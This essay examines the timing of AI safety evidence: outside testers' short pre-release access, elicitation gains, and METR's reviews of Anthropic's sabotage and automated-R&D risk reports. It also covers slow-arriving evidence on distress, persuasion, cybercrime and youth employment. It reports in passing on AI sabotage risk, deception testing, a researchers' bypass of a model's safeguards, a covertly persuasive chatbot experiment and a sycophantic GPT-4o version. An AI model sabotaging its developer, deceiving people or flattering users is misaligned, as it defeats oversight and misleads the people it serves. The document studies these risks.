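
Testers find fewer good methods when they have less time. The blogger miclchen collected published figures for outside testers' access in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The table adds a later case from METR (2026), which tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

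| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
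| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. GPT-5 came closest to this, since METR received its first version of the model four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks. Many developers do not publish how long testers had access, so the typical period could be longer or shorter. Testers also often receive an earlier version than customers do.

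Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 about twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It used its ten days to run a few tests of its own. That was a reasonable use of the time, but it leaves most of the search for better elicitation methods to the developer and to whoever uses the model afterwards.

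### Where later gains come from

A 2023 paper by Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements that people make to a finished model. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement. For example, suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points whenever training compute rises tenfold, and a new technique adds 7 points. The gain is then

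10^(7/10) ≈ 5

so the technique is worth as much as five times the training compute. Most of the techniques in the paper were worth more than that, and some were worth over 20 times the compute. Those that needed extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. The researchers worked from other people's published results on models that are now very old, so their figures are history and a poor guide to what a 2026 model has left to gain.

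Prompting produced some of the most striking early gains. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and a version of GPT-3 went from solving 17.7% of one test set to 78.7%. Today's reasoning models work through problems without being asked, so they already have this gain. Users may still find instructions that help with an unusual task, but a reviewer should expect smaller gains from better wording than in 2022.

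Tools and scaffolds can take longer to arrive because somebody has to build them. A scaffold is the software that runs a model in a loop, passes it the results of its actions and gives it tools. SWE-agent, a scaffold published in April 2024, gave models simple commands for searching and editing code. GPT-4 Turbo had solved 1.3% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, when it had to write each fix in one go from files retrieved for it. With SWE-agent it solved 12.5%. The model had been available for about five months by then, and a thorough test in its first week would have missed most of this ability unless the testers had built something similar.

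Giving a model a larger computing budget can improve its results without any new technique. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated networks with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Testers with enough money can therefore find this kind of gain before release, and those who can't afford to should at least report how the score changes between a small budget and a medium one.

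A rare success, like a rare failure, becomes likely with enough attempts. This helps an attacker only if they can easily recognise a success. An attacker can tell at once whether a program has opened a locked system, but someone with 100 plausible recipes for a chemical would have to test them.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, matters most for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model can refuse to offer fine-tuning or can inspect the training data, but anyone with downloaded weights and enough hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model. OpenAI tried to anticipate this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025 by training versions of the model specifically for biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high risk. Such tests are much better evidence of what fine-tuning could make the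 model do than tests of the ordinary model, but they still give only a lower bound on its capabilities, since someone may later collect better training data.

A model's memory is harder to test in a short window because its benefits build up with use. Suppose a task has five steps, the model succeeds at each step 60% of the time, and a failed step ends the session. The model has an 8% chance of completing the task in a single session, and a 22% chance of completing it in at least one of three fresh sessions. If it keeps notes and can resume at the step where it failed, its chance over three sessions rises to 42%, with the same weights. A model that also learns which approaches work in a particular company could improve for months, and a tester who has ten days and starts with the model's memory empty would see very little of that improvement.

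### A better test or a changed model?

A higher score in December than in March may mean that testers have improved their methods, that the developer has changed the model, or both. To separate these causes, testers have to run the old and new methods on the same frozen version of the model. They also need the original system prompt, tools and filters, which can affect the score.

Suppose a model scored 40% in March, and in December a new method gives 64% on the current version. The reviewers kept the March version and can fill in the other two cells:

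| | Version from March | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| March method | 40% | 45% |
| December method | 58% | 64% |

On the March version, the better method adds 18 points. The model had this ability all along, and the first review missed it. Changes to the model add another 5 or 6 points, depending on the method. Without the March version, the reviewers would know only the total of 24 points and could easily attribute all of it to an update.

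They should also check whether the differences could be due to chance. If each score comes from a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of a difference is about 5 points. The 18-point gain is then clear, but the 6-point one could easily be noise. Using the same tasks in every cell usually makes the comparison more precise.

Changing the test can also move an estimate, even when the model hasn't changed. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of existing models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by roughly half, while the estimate for one old version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. A developer with a rule that applies above a certain time horizon would want to know which set of tasks an estimate came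 from before acting on it.

Better elicitation may not show up in the newest models' test results because the tests are too easy. According to The Decoder, METR gives no precise estimates for time horizons above 16 hours, a range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. When a model solves nearly everything in a test, testers have to write harder tasks or gather evidence from people who use the model, and both take a long time.

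### From 90 days to six

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic (2025) later argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model would sabotage the company's work or contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. Its report relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, 90 days after release. METR broadly agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published on 28 October, 159 days after release.

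By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the review could do little to help people decide whether to use the newest Claude. However, Anthropic had written its argument to cover some future models too. This is useful, but someone then has to check that each new model falls within the argument's scope.

Anthropic was much faster the next year. It released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and finished a version of its sabotage report six days later. METR (2026) published its review of that version on 12 March, 35 days after the release.

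The clearest example of evidence that did not exist at release came from a review of another risk, which took until 8 May, 92 days after release. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument depended heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) objected to the survey's size and how Anthropic asked the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

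METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the release, its own evaluations had suggested that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

If no one reports getting a model to do something, that is stronger evidence that it can't when more people have used it. After three months, thousands of skilled people had reason to try, and a company that succeeded would probably have boasted about it. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence about an ability that people want to hide, such as a new kind of cyberattack. It is also weak evidence about what Anthropic's staff could do with internal tools and far more computing power than most customers can afford.

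### Government tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It appeared 253 days after R1's release, 125 days after an updated R1 and 40 days after V3.1. CAISI reported that the best American model in its comparison solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

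DeepSeek had published the weights, so CAISI did not need its permission to test the models, and other laboratories can repeat the tests on the same versions years later.

CAISI's results came too late to influence the release and were useful mainly to organisations deciding whether to adopt the models. A delay of 40 days is quite good for that purpose, but 253 days is late for any company that chose R1 in its first month. The results are also weaker evidence of what the DeepSeek models could never do. A gap between two models may partly reflect how well the testers knew each one, and a US agency has some interest in American models coming out ahead. Other laboratories can check for these effects by trying their own scaffolds and fine-tuning.

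### Three days in June

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn three days after their release, from 12 June to 1 July 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the US government's directive to national security concerns about the models' cyber abilities.

The Amazon researchers' bypass showed that a safeguard had failed. Anthropic argued, based on its comparison with weaker models, that attackers had gained nothing new. Such a comparison takes little time and few resources, and it addresses the right issue, because an attacker gains little from a restricted model that does only what an unrestricted one can.

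However, the results that researchers got from Fable 5 in at most three days are also only a lower bound on what it can do. Reproducing them with weaker models does not show what Fable 5 would do under the same bypass with a larger budget, a better scaffold and a month of effort. Most of the public technical evidence also comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make its product available again. The government could reasonably have wanted more time, though testing Fable 5 and the weaker models on harder tasks would have settled the matter better than more time alone.

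OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, instead began with a limited preview. Hiscott and colleagues report that the preview was meant to allow an assessment of the model's abilities before the public launch. Customers waited for a product they had never used, which is less disruptive than losing one they have begun to rely on. The preview also gave the government time to look for the kind of surprise that had appeared on Fable 5's third day.

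### What Anthropic concluded in August

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was a wider reassessment that covered the company's models together, including two that it used only internally. It came out on 14 August and described the situation on 15 July. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz remarks that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

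One part of it concerned automated research and development, or R&D. If AI systems speed up AI research, the resulting models may speed it up further, and progress could outrun society's ability to respond. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

- Progress in AI capabilities is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.
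- The increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic describes the threshold as a potential early warning. It worries most about a far more extreme scenario, in which automation compounds until effective computing power grows by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year. A company could cross the threshold while still far from that scenario, so the risk could be low.

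Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

Some evidence came from a newer test, CoBench, in which models look for the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and an internal system called Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score in particular, so the scores are weak evidence of which Mythos model is better. The gap between the scores and 85% is better evidence,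 but only of how close the models are to replacing all the research staff, and AI could double the pace of research well before it could do that.

Anthropic also tracked its models on AECI, its version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Opus models were close to the earlier trend line. The Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic believed AI assistance had not caused the jump. If Anthropic is right, the jump would count towards the first condition but not the second.

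### METR's answer in November

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date Anthropic's report described. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about wording. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two"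 would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error can't show that the true factor is below two.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis of AECI gave a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

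In July, the Mythos models could have been a one-time jump, after which progress would return to its old pace. By October, Anthropic had built more unreleased models, and comparing them made a lasting change look more likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A reviewer who looked only at public releases would have missed that evidence. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so a review schedule that starts from public release would never cover it. METR instead dated models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

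Whether the July models had crossed the threshold also depends on what counts as normal progress. Anthropic's condition uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, but METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If the fastest sustained pace was, say, 20% above the average for the period, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the figure was lower either because tests may have understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

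The second condition leaves room for disagreement too. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the old one. On a strict reading, in which AI must account for the full doubling, the central estimates put Anthropic below the threshold even in October. On Cotra's looser reading, the pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible main cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" it.

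More data would not have settled the matter quickly. Suppose an index used to rise by 1.5 points a month, and each model's score is uncertain by 3 points. If progress doubles, a new model will score 6 points above the old trend after four months, which is enough to notice. But a factor of 2.0 differs from a factor of 1.8 by only 0.3 points a month, so it would take 20 months for that difference to reach 6 points. Scores from several models shorten the wait, while uncertainty about the old trend lengthens it. A company with a threshold of exactly two should decide in advance what it will do if its estimate is 1.8 with a wide margin of error.

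The decision mattered because Anthropic had planned to complete four measures by the time it reached the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes the list: ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and internal jailbreak testing better than its bounty programmes. Anthropic met the jailbreak-testing goal on 6 October. If the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, that measure was at least 83 days late. Treating "roughly two" as two would have taken away some of Anthropic's flexibility in July but given it a clear reason to hurry.

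Outsiders cannot fully judge who was right. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because competitors would want to know what speeds up AI research. But the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of a small team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

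That team had unusually good access. Bot Mutiny reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 27 person-weeks on one kind of risk at one company. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it could not look for better elicitation methods. Its estimate depends on scores Anthropic had collected.

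Its review of another part of the August report was much lighter. Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The review came out on 20 October, only 16 days before the deeper one. Most of the wait for the lighter review evidently wasn't due to the amount of work, and a company could shorten it by giving reviewers the draft and agreeing on terms before the coverage date.

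Anthropic also corrected its February report in the August one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's biological weapons filters that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report did not mention the gap because Anthropic had not noticed it. In August, Anthropic changed its February rating for that risk from very low to low. Better elicitation would not have helped, because the mistake was an assumption about which conversations the filters covered, and in February nobody had checked that assumption against the logs.

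## When do effects on people and society become measurable?

A laboratory can test a model's abilities whenever it has access to the model. The model's effects on people take time to build up and be recorded. Researchers then have to separate them from everything else that happened in the same period by estimating how those people would have fared without the model. So far the wait has ranged from about two months for signs of distress in conversations to almost three years for changes in hiring.

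### Distress among users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, around 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a group that overlaps with the first two. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

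OpenAI also compared an October update of GPT-5 with the version it had released on 15 August. It estimated that the update reduced undesirable responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. It published the figures on 27 October, 73 days after releasing the August version. By then, the update had already replaced that version as ChatGPT's default.

Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 0.07% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, and an automated detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it will flag 560 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the apparent rate is 0.16%, more than twice the true one. If engineers then halve the rate of false alarms, the apparent rate falls by about a third, although the true rate has not changed. OpenAI warns that, for reasons like this, its later measurements may not be comparable with these. Even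 the clinicians who graded the model's responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Many of these people would have been distressed anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were. Researchers need a comparison group to learn whether the model makes people's distress worse, and medical records or follow-up interviews to learn what happened to those people after they closed the app.

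Courts hear about individual cases sooner than researchers can measure such outcomes, but still months after the harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 sued on 26 August, 137 days later. By then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, the model he had used, as ChatGPT's default. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit came 237 days after the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion app. Both complaints quote saved conversations, without which the families could hardly have connected the deaths to a chatbot. Two cases can't establish a typical interval, and most harms never lead to a lawsuit.

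### Shifts in opinion

Effects on opinion are easier to study because researchers can run an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

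Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

A small effect needs a much larger study than a big one. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

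n = 16 / d²

This gives about 120 people for the open conversation and about 14,000 for the covert argument. If the three groups were equal, each had only about 1,050. A rough 95% interval for the covert effect would be −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the covert effect was much smaller than the open one, but it provides little evidence on whether the covert effect was 1 point or 2.

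Even an effect of 1 or 2 points could matter if a consistently politically slanted model had a billion users. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on the whole population would partly have cancelled out, whereas a slanted model would push everyone in the same direction. The experiment also covered only one policy, and the effect might be larger for a topic that comes up every day.

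The size of a measured effect also depends on when it is measured. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A survey on the day of the conversation would have overstated the change that remained a month later by more than a factor of two.

Developers can measure open persuasion before release, since a test takes one conversation with each of a few hundred volunteers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour too. But Tadepalli sees no evidence of this persuasion outside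 such studies. A plausible explanation, from Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. A test before release can measure how persuasive a model is when people listen to it, but measuring how often people listen takes weeks of ordinary use.

### AI-assisted cybercrime

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Three articles by Alexander Martin of The Record, a cybersecurity news site, show how long the effect took to become visible. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding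 rise in exploitation. On 24 November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen such a rise since September.

The public therefore learned of the rise 55 to 84 days after it began. Based on the best official advice, an impact review in early November would probably have concluded that attacks had not increased.

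Companies in Japan reported 166 breaches in April 2026, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access* (2026), a table in Japanese from the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. Companies have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com. The commission had never before released such preliminary statistics.

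However, figures published quickly are less precise. The commission's table notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same breach. Some of the October jump may therefore reflect a few attacks on service providers with many clients. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes an attack on one provider on 13 November that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received from 1 April to 16 October.

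The same article cites a private survey that counted 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses. Until the summer, it had counted fewer than ten a month at such providers. This increase supports the view that something real changed in the autumn and that reviewers should count attacks separately from victims.

None of these figures shows which model the attackers used. The commission's table does not mention AI, and *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve it. The NCSC has better evidence of AI use, but Martin reports that the attackers combine hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The developer of an open model has no logs of its use on other people's machines, and a reseller hides the real customer from the developer.

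### Jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do.

From November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to their less exposed peers, employment of the exposed group was therefore

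0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

of what it would otherwise have been, a shortfall of 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, with no sign that they were dismissing more of them.

The researchers first documented the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. With data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15% by the same measure. Falling recruitment takes a long time to show in total employment because most existing staff stay. A count of new hires can change sooner, so it is a better early indicator.

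Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. These facts fit the AI explanation fairly well.

Education is the biggest problem for this finding. With no adjustments, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Payroll data alone can't show whether the education adjustment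 removes a rival cause, such as a general glut of graduates, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

Remote work is a "better predictor" than AI of the fall in entry-level hiring, according to a London School of Economics study cited in IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds* (2026). In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work alone reduces the 17.9-point difference only to 15.2. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds no detectable effect on employment but 6.7% lower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations. The employment finding is compatible with the ADP data, because a fall among young workers may not show up in a total for all ages. The wage finding conflicts with that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who see the adjustment in jobs and not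 in base pay.

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, took a broader approach with RAISE US in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the institute's estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The institute also concludes that employers are not hiring people in the first place. It cautions that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

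The estimate depends heavily on its baseline. The trend predicts about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is about 31.9 million. If white-collar employment growth had slowed from the trend by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain the whole gap.

Research on graduates may narrow the dispute. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, reports that people who studied the subjects most exposed to AI are settling for lower-paid service work. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks linking degree subjects to later jobs strengthens the evidence for AI's role, though the correction in technology hiring remains a factor. In late 2026, a reviewer can treat the decline in young people's employment as well documented, but its cause as only partly known.

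### Attributing an effect to one model

Even if AI caused the whole decline, nobody could say how much of it was due to Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5. The shortfall grew by 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026. If a single model accounted for a fifth of all AI use in that time, its share of the increase would be less than 1 point. The standard error of the 17.9-point difference is 3.6 points, so the effect of one model would be far too small to detect.

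The problem is worse when people use several models. If researchers compare one model's users with non-users, but 60% of the non-users use a rival model with the same effect, the measured difference will be only 40% of the true effect. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, the study will need about six times as many people.

Versions also change during a study, sometimes without the user's knowledge. OpenAI switches some sensitive conversations to a safer model, so a person who chose GPT-4o may have received the most important replies from another model. Researchers who ask users which model they talked to may therefore get wrong answers about the conversations that matter most to a study of mental health.

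Official data can be late or missing. The US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, and a combined jobs report for October and November came out on 16 December (Maurer, *Delayed Jobs Report Shows Softening Labor Market*, 2025). The government released no October employment data from its household survey because it had suspended collection (Georgia CEO, *Nearly One-in-Four Workers 'Functionally Unemployed'*, 2026). Even in normal months, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the main official sources either do not record what researchers need or have samples too small to track young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

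### Models leave before the evidence arrives

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how the company retires a model. Anthropic first deprecates the model, meaning that it recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date. After retirement, requests to the model fail. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, so an eight-week experiment that started on the day of the notice would finish four days before the model was retired.

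The table gives four examples, and the companies had announced all four end dates in advance. The date for Opus 4 comes from *Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Retire June 15* (2026), the date for Opus 4.1 from sowebsites.co.za (2026), the date for Sonnet 4.5 from Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, and the date for Claude 3 Haiku from Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

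| Model and service | Release | End of access | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, consumer app | 29 September 2025 | 15 May 2026 | 228 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1, API | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 days |
| Claude Opus 4, API | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 389 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Google Cloud | March 2024 | 23 August 2026 | About 29 months |

Sonnet 4.5 stayed on the API after it left the app, so ordinary users lost it well before developers did. Hong counts eight Claude models that Anthropic retired in the twelve months to May 2026. The period of heavy use is even shorter, because many customers switch as soon as a successor is released. Four models from one company are a small sample, and newer ones may last longer. For some current models, Anthropic gives 1 September 2027 as the earliest retirement date.

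The next table compares these lifetimes with the time each kind of evidence took. The intervals start at different points because not all the sources record when exposure began.

| Effect | Evidence | Delay | Was the model still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of distress in conversations | OpenAI's estimates | 73 days after the August version's release | No longer the default |
| Harm that leads to a lawsuit | *Raine v. OpenAI* | 137 days after the death | No longer the default |
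| Change of opinion | Velez and colleagues' experiment | 8 weeks of use, plus analysis | A typical model would be |
| More cyberattacks | The NCSC's statement | 55–84 days after the rise began | Unknown, since the models are unidentified |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study | Almost 3 years after ChatGPT's launch | The original model was long gone |

Researchers can finish short experiments and counts of conversations while a model is still on sale, but studies of jobs take longer than that, and studies of education or long-term health probably do too. A developer that promised to review each model's impact would often be reviewing one it no longer sold, with results too unclear to attribute to that model.

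### Reviewing a family or a product

It makes sense to review slow effects by model family, such as the GPT-5 series, or by product, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code. A product lasts for years and keeps many of the same users, so their exposure accumulates even as the models change. Its developer can also still act on the findings. For example, if people become too attached to a chatbot because it remembers everything and is always available, the developer can change those features whichever model is running.

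Reviewing a family of models together can hide a bad version, because its effects are averaged with those of the others. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days. If its effects ended when OpenAI rolled it back, four bad days would make up only about 4% of a 90-day average. A family review therefore needs the exact dates of every version and the number of people who used each one. The developer should also define the family in advance, so that it can't later add harmless models to dilute a bad result.

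Capability and safeguard reassessments should still cover individual models, since two models in the same family can differ greatly in what they can do or how easily people can misuse them. Studies of effects on crime and employment often need to cover more than one family, and an economy-wide study needs data from several developers.

### What to collect at release

A later study depends on records that someone started keeping early enough. It first needs a baseline, meaning measurements from before people had access to the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended some of their data back to 2018, which revealed two things that a series starting in 2022 would have missed. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, but by November 2022 their relative position was roughly back to where it had been before.

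Some baselines can be public and permanent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates a dashboard of employment by age and exposure to AI every month. A reviewer can use that series to look for changes after any new release, without setting up a new study. Developers need to do the same for their own products by asking users fixed questions about wellbeing and dependence before and after each major launch.

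The second requirement is staggered access. If a developer gives a new model to a random half of its users four weeks before the others, the late group shows what would have happened without it. Let A₀ and A₁ be the rate of some problem in the early group before and after it gets the model, and B₀ and B₁ the rates in the late group on the same dates. The estimated effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

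Suppose signs of emotional reliance rise from 0.150% to 0.180% in the early group and from 0.150% to 0.165% in the late group. The model's effect is 0.015 percentage points, half the 0.030-point rise that a before-and-after comparison of the early group would show. The other half comes from something that affected both groups, such as the season or a news story.

The developer needs more than a million people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. The developer of a popular chatbot has enough users to do this within a week, but no university can recruit that many. Developers therefore have a good reason to run such comparisons themselves and let outsiders check the design and the data.

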